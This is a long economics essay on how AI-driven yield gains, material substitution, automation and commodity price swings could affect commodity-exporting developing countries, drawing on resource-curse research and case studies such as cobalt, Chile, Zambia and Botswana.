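The most useful benchmark for AI crop advice is a review by Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach, who pooled trials of mobile-phone advice in Africa and India and found that yields rose by about 4 per cent. Those trials predate chatbots, which can answer farmers' own questions in their own languages, so AI may do better. Yields were reportedly 21 per cent higher in a pilot that combined AI advice with soil tests and online sales for about 7,000 chilli growers in Telangana. But the pilot had no randomly chosen comparison group, and farmers who sign up may differ from those who don't.

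If advice raised yields by 4 per cent on every farm in the world over ten years, it would add 0.4 percentage points a year to s. With d + u at 0.5, this would lower crop prices by 0.8 per cent a year, slightly more than the historical downward trend in commodity prices. The true effect would be smaller because large farms in rich countries already have good advice. Advice would help poor farmers most, unlike driverless trucks, which are worth most where drivers earn high wages.

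### AI that saves energy and chemicals

Google DeepMind, working with an equipment maker, let an AI system run the cooling plants of two commercial buildings in live trials. The plants used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other than under their existing controls. Cooling takes roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, so an 11 per cent saving in every building would reduce electricity use by about 1 per cent, or some 300 terawatt-hours a year. Data centres' electricity use will probably grow by more than that by 2030. The two trials also provide little evidence about small room air conditioners, which have few settings to improve.

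The American manufacturer John Deere sells sprayers that use cameras to recognise weeds and spray only those. The company reported that its customers used 59 per cent less herbicide on average in 2024, a figure that has the weakness of coming from the seller. Even if it is right, it hardly affects developing countries' exports, because few of them depend on exporting the raw materials in weedkiller. Savings in fertiliser would matter more, because they would affect phosphate exporters such as Morocco and Jordan. The Telangana pilot reported a 5 per cent saving in fertiliser. Many African farmers use so little fertiliser that good advice would lead them to buy more, which would make r negative in those places.

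### Materials designed with AI

A substitute for copper or lithium could hurt an exporter far more than buyers using the metal more sparingly. AI has sped up the first step in finding one, which is identifying candidate materials. In 2023, Google DeepMind published 380,000 crystal structures that its model predicted to be stable. Researchers at a robotic laboratory in California reported that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, but other chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of the 41 was new.

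Microsoft and an American government laboratory used software to screen 32 million candidate materials for a solid battery electrolyte, the part that carries charge between the electrodes, and built small working batteries with one of the best. The material replaces up to 70 per cent of the lithium in such an electrolyte with sodium. It also contains yttrium, a metal that comes mostly from China, so its use would shift demand from lithium exporters to another mining country.

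Before a material that works in a laboratory cell can go into mass production, manufacturers have to find a cheap process for making it, test whether it will last for years of use and rebuild their production lines. None of these AI-designed materials has yet taken a noticeable share of any mineral's market. More capable AI could shorten these steps to production too, since much of the work consists of experiments that automated laboratories could run in parallel.

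### Cobalt and the batteries that do without it

Cobalt is the largest recent case of substitution. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's supply. Many electric-car batteries contain cobalt, but lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries do not, and their share of the electric-car market rose from less than a tenth in 2020 to nearly half in 2024. LFP batteries store less energy for their weight, but they are cheaper, and Chinese manufacturers learned to pack the cells tightly enough to give cars sufficient range. Makers of nickel-based batteries also reduced the amount of cobalt they used after its price spiked in 2018.

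AI had no part in inventing the LFP battery chemistry. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas published it in 1997, and it spread because of factory engineering and low cost. The case shows that a substitute can take over a market quickly, but also that it may not harm exporters until decades after its discovery.

Rough figures show how much cobalt the switch saved. Suppose nickel-based batteries held 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 0.14 in 2024. With LFP at 10 and 50 per cent of the market, the average across all batteries fell from 0.18 to 0.07 kilograms, or by about 21 per cent a year. That is more than twice as fast as Chilean nitrate lost its market share to synthetics. But carmakers installed about 160 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2020 and 950 in 2024, so

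- cobalt use in 2020 was 160 million kWh × 0.18 kg = about 29,000 tonnes;
- cobalt use in 2024 was 950 million kWh × 0.07 kg = about 67,000 tonnes;
- at the 2020 recipe, cobalt use in 2024 would have been about 171,000 tonnes.

Cobalt miners thus sold carmakers more than twice as much as before, but missed out on sales of another 100,000 tonnes a year, over a third of world mine output. They fared more like rubber growers than nitrate miners. If electric car sales level off while LFP batteries keep spreading, cobalt use in cars will fall.

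### The rebound effect

The last figure overstates the loss, because fewer people would have bought electric cars if batteries had stayed expensive. When a technology saves a resource, products made with it get cheaper and people buy more of them, which economists call the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described the extreme case in 1865, when Britain's coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient.

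Suppose AI cuts the amount of a resource needed for each unit of a service by x per cent. If the resource makes up a share m of the service's cost, and demand for the service has a price elasticity of ε, use of the resource falls by about

x · (1 − ε·m) per cent.

If route planning saves 10 per cent of a lorry's diesel, diesel is 30 per cent of the cost of haulage (m = 0.3) and ε is 1, haulage gets 3 per cent cheaper and firms send 3 per cent more freight. Diesel use then falls by about 7 per cent instead of 10. Total use rises only if ε·m is above 1. With m at 0.8 and ε at 2, a 10 per cent saving per unit raises total use by about 6 per cent.

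Such a rebound is unlikely for most minerals, because they are a small part of what the final product costs. The copper in a data centre costs about half a million dollars per megawatt at 2026 prices, while the building and its chips cost tens of millions per megawatt. Halving the copper would therefore make computing hardly any cheaper, so demand for computing would barely rise and copper use would fall by nearly half. Fuels are a much larger share of the cost of flights, heating and electricity, so exporters of oil and gas can expect more rebound than exporters of metals.

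The r in the price equation should be the saving after this direct rebound. The equation already includes two other kinds of rebound. The term d covers the extra purchases by other buyers when the commodity price falls, and g covers the rise in world income from the saving.

Rebound can also raise demand for a different commodity. LFP batteries, which contain no cobalt, made electric cars cheaper, and an electric car contains several times as much copper as a petrol car. The Congo sells both metals, so it lost on cobalt and gained on copper from the switch to LFP.

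### When more output means less income

Better technology for producing commodities can hurt exporters even if no substitute appears. Jagdish Bhagwati showed in 1958 that a country's growth can worsen its terms of trade so much that it ends up poorer, and he called this immiserising growth.

Suppose all cocoa exporters adopt a technology that raises the harvest by 20 per cent, and the price elasticity of demand, d, is 0.4. To sell 20 per cent more cocoa, they have to accept a price 37 per cent lower (1.2 to the power of −1/0.4 is 0.63). Their revenue then falls by 24 per cent (1.2 × 0.63 = 0.76). If d is 0.8, the price falls by 20 per cent and revenue by about 4.5 per cent. Revenue rises only if d is above 1.

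A single country can do this to itself only if it supplies much of the market. If its share of world output is k, the price elasticity of demand for its own exports is

(d + (1 − k)·u) / k.

Zambia mines about 4 per cent of the world's copper. If the elasticity of world demand (d) is 0.2 and the elasticity of other producers' supply (u) is 0.3, Zambia faces a demand elasticity of about 12, so it can expand output with little effect on the price. Chile, with a quarter of the market, faces an elasticity of about 1.7 and still earns more by producing more. For cobalt, the Congo faces an elasticity of only about 0.6, taking its market share (k) as 0.75, d as 0.4 and u as 0.1, so it would earn less by producing more.

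The Congo's cobalt earnings fell as its output grew. According to the US Geological Survey, it mined about 144,000 tonnes in 2022 and 220,000 in 2024, while the average price dropped from about $63,500 to $26,500 a tonne. At those prices, the value of its output fell by 36 per cent, from $9.1 billion to $5.8 billion, even though tonnage rose by 53 per cent. The price fell partly because it had been unusually high in 2022, and cobalt-free LFP batteries held back demand.

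This did not make the country as a whole poorer. Most of its cobalt is mined together with copper, and companies expanded the mines largely for the copper, which brought in more money than was lost on cobalt. Low cobalt prices also do little to reduce supply, because a mine that covers its costs with copper keeps operating.

### Who gains when only some exporters adopt AI

For a small exporter, the outcome depends on what its rivals do. In the table, AI lets a mine produce 20 per cent more at any given price, d is 0.2 and u is 0.3. The exporter has 4 per cent of the world copper market, as Zambia does.

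| Who adopts AI | World price | Exporter's output | Exporter's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this exporter | −2% | +19% | +18% |
| Every producer | −31% | +8% | −25% |
| Everyone except this exporter | −30% | −10% | −37% |

The exporter is better off adopting the technology whatever the others do. But if all of them adopt it, they all earn less than if none had, and the gain goes to copper buyers. A small producer can't avoid this loss by refusing the technology, because that leads to the outcome in the bottom row.

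The bottom row shows the risk for countries that get AI late. So far, most driverless trucks are in China, Australia and Canada. Many of them carry coal and iron ore, so an iron ore exporter such as Guinea is more exposed than a copper exporter such as Zambia. Low wages make it sensible for each mine to delay, but it still has to accept a world price that depends partly on the mines that have already switched to driverless trucks.

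Demand growth would weaken all three results. If transformative AI made world income grow by 10 per cent a year and the income elasticity were 0.6, demand for copper would rise by 20 per cent in about three years, and the price would return to its starting level. At today's growth of 3 per cent, this would take about ten years. The measured gains are also much smaller than 20 per cent, and they arrive over many years.

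Many crop exporters also import food, so higher grain yields everywhere would offset part of the loss on their own crop by making those imports cheaper. Terms of trade would worsen most if AI raised yields of cocoa, coffee or tea, which only developing countries export, but did little to lower the prices of the goods those countries import.

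## What commodity income has done for the countries that earn it

A rise in the copper price makes copper exporters richer at once, but many past windfalls brought little lasting benefit. Economists call this the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource-rich countries grow more slowly or have worse governments. It could affect most low-income countries, since nearly 90 per cent of them are commodity exporters (World Bank 2026).

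Much of the research compares countries that depend on commodities with countries that do not. Studies that follow countries through price rises and falls are the better guide to AI's effects, because AI would change the price of what a country already sells. But the comparisons came first, and most explanations of how commodity income affects a country come from them.

### Slow growth in commodity-exporting countries

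Sachs and Warner (1997), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, compared countries' exports of farm products, minerals and fuels as a share of GDP in 1970 with their growth over the next twenty years. The average share was 16 per cent. Countries with twice that share grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than countries at the average, controlling only for starting income. The gap was slightly larger after also controlling for openness to trade, investment, the rule of law and changes in the terms of trade. The smallest estimate, 0.6 points, came from regressions that treated the 1970s and the 1980s separately. Losing one point of growth a year for twenty years leaves income about 18 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Of the 23 developing countries in the top quarter by commodity exports, only Malaysia and Mauritius grew by 2 per cent a year per person,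 and both did so largely by exporting manufactures.

In the 1970s, when commodity prices soared, countries whose terms of trade improved more grew faster. But countries with large commodity sectors still grew more slowly than other countries whose terms of trade had changed by the same amount.

A high share of commodities in GDP can also result from slow growth. Suppose two countries each export copper worth $1 billion a year. One has a GDP of $20 billion, so its copper share is 5 per cent. The other has a GDP of $2 billion, because corrupt officials have scared off everyone except the mining company, so its share is 50 per cent. A regression will link the second country's slow growth to copper, although the officials are to blame. Sachs and Warner checked for this by adding growth in the 1960s to their regressions, and their results changed little, but a single decade of past growth is a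 crude measure of how well a country works.

Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008), in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, separated dependence, the share of resource exports in the economy, from abundance, the value of resources in the ground. Once they allowed for the effect of institutions on dependence, dependence had no effect on growth, and abundance raised it. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, replied that the World Bank figures used to measure abundance are proportional to current resource rent (income above the cost of extraction). A country that extracts a lot because it is well run therefore looks rich in resources, and the benefits of being well run can be mistaken for an effect of abundance. They also found a data error and several statistical faults in the earlier paper.

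Other economists compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as geography or colonial history. According to Collier and Goderis's *Commodity Prices and Growth* (2011), Manzano and Rigobon found that the link Sachs and Warner had reported between commodity exports and slow growth disappeared in such comparisons. Regressions across countries can show that the two went together after 1970, even after accounting for a handful of measured differences, but an unmeasured factor could have caused both.

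### Dutch disease

Sachs and Warner favour Dutch disease, the explanation Williamson gave for the nineteenth century. The term comes from the Netherlands, where large gas fields were discovered in the late 1950s. The Dutch currency then rose in real terms, and manufacturing employment declined steadily through the 1960s and 1970s.

The process starts when a mining company or a government brings its extra dollars home and spends them. Demand for local currency pushes up the exchange rate, or, if the government fixes the rate, local prices and wages rise instead. Builders and hairdressers have no foreign competitors, so they can charge more, but a factory that exports cannot. If it sells a shirt for $10, spends $6 of that on wages and $3 on cloth and power, and wages then rise by 20 per cent in dollars, each shirt costs $10.20 to make and the factory loses money. The workers move to building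 sites and shops. Because mining employs so few people that it hardly competes for these workers, the damage comes from the spending.

A country that loses the factory can use its copper income to import shirts, and the Netherlands itself remained one of the richest countries in the world. The loss does lasting harm if factories teach skills that raise productivity for years afterwards, or if the copper income ends after people have forgotten how to run a clothing business. Sachs and Warner concede that the special value of manufacturing is "somewhat speculative". Their data fit the rest of the account, since resource-heavy economies had slower growth in manufactured exports and more services relative to manufacturing. But countries that were never going to build many factories would show the same pattern.

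If mines took about a decade to catch up with demand in an AI boom, as they did during China's boom, high copper prices would last long enough to close factories but not long enough for copper to replace them as a source of income.

### Institutions and the contest for rent

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik offer a different explanation in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006). In their model, entrepreneurs choose between running a business and grabbing resource rent, for instance by lobbying for licences or bribing officials. Where courts and the civil service work badly, grabbing is more profitable. Each entrepreneur who leaves business reduces demand for what the others sell, so their profits fall and more of them leave. The lost production is worth more than the resource windfall.

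The quality of institutions in the model is the resource income a producer receives relative to a grabber, from 0 to 1. Everyone stays in business if this quality is at least

R / (R + profits from production)

where R is total resource rent. If rent is 20 and potential profits are 80, a quality of 0.2 is enough. If a price boom doubles the rent to 40, the country needs 0.33. A boom can therefore push a country into the grabbing contest although its institutions have not changed.

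Mehlum and colleagues tested this with Sachs and Warner's data on 87 countries from 1965 to 1990, adding an index of institutional quality based on ratings of corruption, the rule of law and the risk of expropriation. The table shows the difference in annual growth, in percentage points, that their estimates imply when a country's primary exports or mineral output are larger by 10 per cent of GDP.

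| Institutional quality | Primary exports | Mineral output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

For primary exports, the harm disappears only when institutional quality reaches 0.93, a level that 15 of the 87 countries reached, including the United States, Canada, Norway and Australia. For minerals, it disappears at about 0.6, which is much easier to reach, and above that level minerals help. Because the two thresholds are so far apart, it is hard to draw a precise cutoff from these regressions.

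The evidence is also weaker than the table makes it look. Without the African countries, the estimated benefit of better institutions shrinks and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. The ratings date from the 1980s, well after the start of the growth they are meant to explain, and a rating agency may rate a country lower because its economy has done badly.

Resource income may also make institutions worse. A government that taxes its citizens needs records, collectors and some degree of consent, and it gains when their businesses grow. If it collects 20 per cent of non-mining income, growth worth 1 per cent of GDP in that part of the economy brings it 0.2 per cent of GDP. If it relies on royalties and collects only 5 per cent, the same growth brings a quarter as much, so it gains less revenue from building a road or school. Rulers can also spend royalties on staying in power.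 *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), by Mehlum and colleagues, cites an argument by Acemoglu and co-authors that mineral wealth gave Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo until 1997, the money to do so. The paper calls the combined effect a double resource curse. Sachs and Warner found weaker rule of law in resource-heavy countries, but estimated that this lowered their GDP by only about 7 per cent after twenty years, much less than the total gap.

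Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. If AI did most of the work, they argue, governments and companies everywhere would lose their reason to invest in people, as some oil states have. The analogy is strongest for taxes, because payroll and income taxes would shrink and levies on AI firms might have to replace them. It is weaker for ownership, since states own most of the world's oil but private firms own the leading AI systems, and competition between those firms could pass much of the rent on to customers. Norway also shows that a country with strong courts and a strong parliament can find oil and keep educating its people. AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because a Nigerian engineer could find work abroad, while AI might lower the value of that engineer's skills everywhere. Most commodity exporters would collect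 little AI revenue, but they would face a stronger version of the resource curse. In Korinek and Stiglitz's labour-saving case, resource prices rise while wages fall, so a copper state's budget would depend more on mining revenue and less on its workers.

### After a price rise

Collier and Goderis used data on about 120 countries from 1963 to 2008 to trace what happened after the world price of a country's exports changed. Few countries can move world prices, so a country's own growth is unlikely to have caused a price rise, which removes the main weakness of comparisons based on export shares.

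One study found that a commodity boom raised output at first but lowered it in the long run. In a country with net commodity exports worth 20 per cent of GDP, a 10 per cent price rise added about 0.5 per cent to output within three years. In Zambia and Nigeria, whose commodity exports were 35 per cent of GDP, a lasting 10 per cent price rise eventually left GDP per person 5.2 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The higher price added purchasing power worth 3.5 per cent of GDP, so people ended up a little poorer. About half of the loss of output was still to come after 11 to 13 years.

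Higher fuel and mineral prices had a harmful long-run effect, except in countries with sufficiently good governance. Higher crop prices did not, which fits the idea that the trouble comes from rent. Anyone with suitable land can plant more cocoa, so competition keeps the rent low and there is less to fight over.

The World Bank's forecasts imply that copper will become 25 per cent more expensive in 2026. If that rise lasts, a country whose copper exports are 20 per cent of GDP gains purchasing power worth 5 per cent of GDP straight away, and its output is about 1 per cent higher after three years. On Collier and Goderis's estimates, its output would eventually be about 7 per cent lower than without the boom, unless the country is well governed. A data centre boom would therefore help copper exporters for some years but could leave the worst-governed worse off in the 2040s.

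That forecast deserves some suspicion. The data cover 120 countries over 46 years, but commodity prices tend to boom together, so the sample includes only about two large booms. It also ends in 2008, before the long-run effects of the second could show. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 1970s boom and the weak years after it, when high interest rates and a debt crisis hit many of the same countries. The equation also assumes that price rises and falls have equal and opposite effects. It therefore implies that a lasting fall in the oil price would raise Nigeria's output in the long run, which is hard to believe without substantial reform.

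Windfalls vanish partly because governments spend them. The World Bank's *Navigating Volatility* (2026) studied 88 commodity exporters and found that a 1 per cent rise in prices increased both government revenue and spending by about 0.4 per cent after five years. Sovereign wealth funds and fiscal rules have become more common since 2000 but have done little to restrain spending after large price rises.

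If the price boom comes from AI, fewer people may share in it directly, because driverless trucks reduce the number of mining jobs and foreign owners take part of the profit. More of the country's gains then come as royalties and taxes, and ordinary people benefit only to the extent that the government spends that money well.

### After a price fall

Commodity price falls lower GDP much sooner than price rises lift it. *The asymmetric effects of commodity price shocks in emerging economies* (Gazzani, Herrera and Vicondoa, 2026) uses quarterly data from 1994 to 2019 for 13 countries, including Chile, Indonesia, Peru and South Africa. An unexpected 1 per cent fall in the price of a country's commodity exports, relative to American producer prices, lowered its GDP by almost 0.2 per cent within two quarters. The effect faded after about five quarters. A rise of the same size lifted GDP only after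 two years, although price rises in this period lasted longer than falls. If the effect is proportional to the size of the fall, a 20 per cent price fall would lower GDP by nearly 4 per cent at the low point.

Limits on foreign borrowing seem to explain why a fall in commodity prices hurts a country more than an equal rise helps it. Suppose a country earns 100, of which 20 comes from copper, and lenders let it owe up to 40 per cent of its income. If the copper price falls by a quarter, income drops to 95 and the debt limit to 38. A country that already owes 40 has lost 5 in income and must also repay 2, so it has to cut its spending by 7. A country that owes only 30 can borrow 5 and cut nothing. When the price rises, the limit rises too, but the country doesn't have to borrow more, so there is no matching boost to spending. A falling currency tightens the limit further, because it reduces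 the dollar value of what the country earns at home.

Gazzani and colleagues found signs of such a squeeze. After price falls, the interest premium on government bonds jumped and foreign capital left, while after price rises neither changed much. Countries with fixed and floating exchange rates reacted alike. Dembélé, Coulibaly and colleagues (2026), in *On the asymmetric effect of commodity terms of trade shocks on growth*, also found that price falls reduce growth and that price rises do not reliably increase it, especially in countries that export farm goods. But in their data the exchange rate regime mattered, as countries with fixed rates absorbed shocks faster but lost some competitiveness.

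All 13 countries that Gazzani and colleagues studied can sell bonds abroad, but many of the poorest exporters cannot. The best evidence on these exporters is *Commodity export dependence, external shocks and agrifood systems* (Nalin 2026), a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). It covers commodity-dependent low-income and lower-middle-income countries from 1988 to 2022 and estimates, separately for each year after a shock, how far the economy had moved from its expected path. When the commodity terms of trade worsened, GDP, investment and spending fell for a sustained period and debt ratios rose. The harm was greater in countries that already had high debts.

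Trade balances worsened in the poor countries Nalin studied but improved in the emerging economies. One possible reason is that emerging economies lose their private lenders in a slump and have to cut imports sharply, whereas poorer countries borrow more from governments and development banks, which keep lending. This spreads the hardship over time but leaves poorer countries with more debt.

Debt would rise as a share of GDP even without new borrowing. If a government's dollar debt is worth 60 per cent of GDP, and GDP measured in dollars falls by a tenth, the ratio rises to 67 per cent. Interest rates then rise too, and the World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* (2026) finds that they rise more steeply the higher the debt already is. An older, rough estimate cited by the OECD covers a set of price slumps that directly cost countries 6.8 per cent of GDP, and puts the total loss of income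 at 14 per cent.

The World Bank's revenue estimate implies that if AI lowered a commodity's price by 20 per cent, an average exporting government would lose about 8 per cent of its revenue within five years. For a government that collects 20 per cent of GDP in revenue, the loss would be 1.6 per cent of GDP, more than many low-income governments spend on health. Farm exporters would probably start from a weaker position because they save less in good years. Energy exporters' budget balances, before interest, improve by about 0.9 per cent of GDP a year in booms and worsen by 1.1 per cent a year in slumps, while those of farm exporters hardly differ between booms and slumps.

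A commodity price that fell by 2 per cent a year would give governments time to adjust, and estimates of the damage from sudden price falls apply poorly to such a gradual decline. But lenders look ahead, so a convincing substitute for copper could raise Zambia's borrowing costs years before the copper price fell.

### Chile and Zambia, Botswana and Nigeria

Chile and Zambia both sell copper at the same world price, so the price alone cannot explain why they did so differently. From 2001 Chile based its budget on an independent expert panel's estimate of the long-run copper price. When the price soared, the government saved the extra revenue, and by the end of 2008 its stabilisation fund held about $20 billion, roughly a tenth of GDP. It drew on the fund in 2009, when the copper price and the world economy slumped.

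When the copper price collapsed in the mid-1970s, Zambia's government borrowed in the hope that it would recover. The debt piled up, investment in the mines nearly stopped, and copper output fell from about 700,000 tonnes a year to about 250,000 by 2000. Creditors cancelled most of the debt in the mid-2000s, as the next copper boom began. Zambia then sold $3 billion of bonds to foreign investors between 2012 and 2015, while the copper price was falling, and defaulted in 2020. Chile was several times richer than Zambia throughout, with more taxpayers, more bankers and a larger home economy, so its budget rule cannot be the only reason it did better.

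Nigeria is perhaps the most dramatic example of the resource curse, according to van der Ploeg's *Natural Resources* (2011). Its income per person was about the same in 2000 as in 1970, after three decades of oil exports. Botswana had the fastest growth in the world after 1965, and diamonds took it from one of the poorest countries to a middle-income one. Mehlum and colleagues put diamonds at 40 per cent of its GDP. Acemoglu and co-authors credit Botswana's institutions for its success. But in 1970 Botswana had well under a million people to share the diamonds, while Nigeria had more than 50 million and had just come out of a civil war. Botswana's growth also came from new mines rather than good prices. Sachs and Warner point out that diamond exports were only about 5 per cent of its GDP in 1970.

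Botswana shows how substitutes can hurt a commodity exporter. Laboratory-grown diamonds, which buyers cannot tell from mined ones by eye, have become far cheaper. As sales of mined stones fell, Botswana's economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2024. Half a century of well-managed diamond income had given the country roads, schools and savings, but it still had little else to export.

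## Automation, trade and the loss of manufacturing

When diamond sales fell, Botswana had little else to export. Countries that have escaped this kind of dependence, such as Malaysia and Mauritius, mostly did so by manufacturing exports with low-wage labour. If AI lets rich countries sew shirts and assemble telephones with few workers, fewer countries may be able to follow this path. Countries that cannot sell shirts may grow more coffee instead, which would lower its price for all growers.

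### Fewer factory jobs at lower incomes

As a country gets richer, manufacturing's share of jobs usually rises, then falls as people spend more on services and factories need fewer workers per unit of output. In premature deindustrialisation, the fall starts at a lower income than it did in the countries that industrialised earlier. *Premature deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2016) documents this with data on 42 countries from around 1950 to 2012. Before 1990, manufacturing's share of jobs typically peaked at 21.5 per cent, when income per person reached about $11,000 in 1990 prices. After 1990, it peaked at 18.9 per cent, at an income of about $4,300. Manufacturing's share of output also seems to have peaked earlier, but that estimate is much less precise.

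The table shows the change in manufacturing's share, in percentage points, from the 1950s (the 1960s for Africa) to the period after 2000. Rodrik adjusted the figures for changes in income and population. "n.s." marks changes that are not statistically significant.

| Group | Share of jobs | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | −9.6 | +2.1 (n.s.) |
| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Asia | +0.4 (n.s.) | +4.4 |
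| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |
| Manufactures under 75% of exports | −12.0 | −12.3 |
| Manufactures over 75% of exports | −8.9 | +1.2 (n.s.) |

Latin America lost the most, and Asia lost nothing. The last two rows are the most relevant to commodity exporters. Countries that exported few manufactured goods lost both factory output and factory jobs, while established exporters of manufactured goods lost only jobs.

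The African result is fragile, and disappears when Mauritius, a successful clothing exporter, is added to the ten other African countries. Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021), in *A manufacturing renaissance?*, used newer data on 51 economies, 18 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. In the sub-Saharan countries, manufacturing's share of jobs rose by 1.2 points between 2010 and 2018, to 8.4 per cent. They found no such rise when they used only Rodrik's countries. The underlying statistics are also poor. In Ethiopia, manufacturing jobs grew by 2.7 per cent a year between 2005 and 2013 according to a labour force survey, but by 14.6 per cent a year over almost the same period according to surveys of small firms.

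Even if the African recovery is real, it does little to reduce commodity dependence. Most of the new jobs were in small, unregistered firms that probably sold to local customers. A carpenter in Kumasi who makes chairs for the neighbours counts as a manufacturing worker in the statistics but earns no foreign currency, so Ghana still pays for its imports with cocoa, gold and oil.

### Cheaper manufactures and closed factories

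Rodrik offers different explanations for rich and poor countries. In rich countries, factories became more productive faster than the rest of the economy, and customers did not buy enough extra goods to keep all the workers busy. That cannot explain the losses of a small developing country, which can sell whatever its factories make at the world price. More productive factories would give it more manufacturing jobs. In Rodrik's model, such a country's manufacturing share of jobs rises or falls with the sum

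change in the price of manufactures + productivity growth in factories − productivity growth elsewhere,

where the price is the world price relative to other goods. Suppose the price falls by 3 per cent a year because of automation abroad, and productivity in the country's factories grows 2 points faster than in its other industries. The sum is −1, so manufacturing shrinks although local factories are improving. If 1 per cent more workers add 0.6 per cent to output in every industry, a manufacturing share of 10 per cent drops to about 8 per cent in ten years. A commodity boom pushes in the same direction by making other work pay better, as in Dutch disease.

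The price fall that closes the factories also makes a commodity exporter's imports cheaper. If commodity exports worth 30 per cent of GDP keep their price and pay for manufactures, the 3 per cent fall raises the country's real income by about 0.9 per cent a year. AI that made manufactures cheap would therefore increase the country's purchasing power but make it harder for the country to start exporting anything but commodities. Williamson described much the same combination for the nineteenth century.

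Whether this leaves a country worse off depends on what factories provide besides their output. Rodrik lists three advantages of factories: their productivity tends to catch up with that of the world's leaders, they hire many unskilled workers, and they can sell abroad when customers at home are poor. The paper documents the decline of manufacturing but does not measure how much growth countries lost as a result.

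### What industrial robots did to trade

Mexico is the best-studied case of the effects of automation abroad. For decades, American firms have shipped parts to Mexican plants, which assemble them and send back finished goods. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, compared Mexican local labour markets between 1990 and 2015 by how much competition their export workers faced from American robots. The measure combines each area's export jobs by industry in 1990, the number of robots each American industry later installed, and that industry's reliance on Mexican imports. Because other factors, such as weak demand for American cars, could have affected both robot adoption and Mexican jobs, Faber used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the part of American adoption driven by better and cheaper robots.

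Faber estimates that American robots eliminated about 270,000 jobs in Mexico, or roughly half a per cent of its employment. Machine operators with little education were the most affected, and Mexican exports and the number of exporting plants also fell. The study *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* found that one more robot per thousand American workers, about twice the increase between 2004 and 2014, lowered growth in exports per worker from Mexico to the United States by 6.7 per cent. But it found no effect on overall wage employment, so the job losses are less certain than the trade losses.

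For rich countries as a group, by contrast, Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018), in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, found that when an industry used 10 per cent more robots relative to its workforce, its imports from less developed countries rose by 6.1 per cent and its exports to them rose by 11.8 per cent. Parts and components made up most of the additional imports. Robots lowered costs, so the rich country's factories sold more and bought more inputs.

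The two findings conflict less than they seem to because, as Faber notes, the rise in imports disappears when Artuc and colleagues look at the United States alone. The effect also depends on what a country sells. *North-South Trade* (2023), which uses data on individual Latin American exporters, found that robots abroad reduced an exporter's sales when they were in its own industry but raised them when they were elsewhere along the value chain, for instance in the industries that buy its products.

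The same robots can have both effects. Suppose a rich-country car maker spends $6,000 per car on imported assembly work and parts. Robots then replace half of the imported assembly, and lower prices raise car sales by 20 per cent.

| Supplier country | Earnings per car before | Per car after | Change in total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly assembly | $4,000 assembly + $2,000 parts | $4,000 | −20% |
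| Mostly parts | $500 assembly + $5,500 parts | $5,750 | +15% |

If car sales rise by only 5 per cent, the first country loses 30 per cent and the second gains almost nothing. The outcome therefore depends on how much automation cuts costs. The worst machines for poor suppliers are those that are good enough to replace workers but do not make production much cheaper, which Daron Acemoglu calls "so-so automation".

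An exporter of copper or rubber is in a similar position to the parts supplier, since making more cars takes more of both. But countries new to manufacturing usually start with assembly, so robots helped existing suppliers more than countries that had not yet built an export industry.

### From industrial robots to AI

These studies cover machines that repeat programmed movements, such as welding a car body. Such machines mostly cannot handle limp cloth, which is one reason people still sew nearly all the world's clothes. The permanent terms-of-trade loss that Alonso and colleagues simulated for exporters of unskilled labour would require machines that can do such work cheaply. AI could make those machines possible by letting robots see what they handle and adjust to it. *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (AI Frontiers, December 2025) said it was still too early for concrete evidence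 of AI's effect on manufacturing.

Adidas's "Speedfactories" show that automation can work without bringing production back to rich countries. The company built one in Germany and one in the United States, which together made 500,000 pairs of shoes a year with about 160 workers, while a typical Asian factory employs more than 1,000. Adidas closed both by 2020 and moved some of the technology to its suppliers in Asia, where it already made most of its shoes. Automation may keep production in Vietnam and China instead of returning it to Germany. Either way, shoemaking does not move to an African country that hoped to take it over as Asian wages rise.

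### Call centres and software

Several African governments hoped to skip manufacturing and sell office work over the internet. Kenya's government wants a million outsourcing jobs within five years, and Rwanda has spent heavily on internet connections for the same purpose. According to AI Frontiers, remote work for foreign companies pays two to four times as much as manufacturing. UNCTAD's test of commodity dependence counts only goods, so a tea-exporting country that added call centres would still be classed as commodity-dependent. But it would have a second source of foreign currency when tea prices fell.

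AI can already do much of this work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners improved most. At that rate, the firm would need about 13 per cent fewer workers to handle the same number of problems. The assistant dates from 2020–21 and only advised workers, whereas later systems can answer customers themselves.

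Early data on contracts and jobs point to small losses. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in writing jobs on a large online platform got 2 per cent fewer monthly contracts and earned 5 per cent less after the release of ChatGPT. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced about 12,000 job cuts, 2 per cent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed mismatched skills rather than AI. The Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing in 2024, when its trade association counted 1.8 million workers. These figures mostly predate AI systems that can complete long tasks on their own, so they are weak evidence of conditions at the end of 2026.

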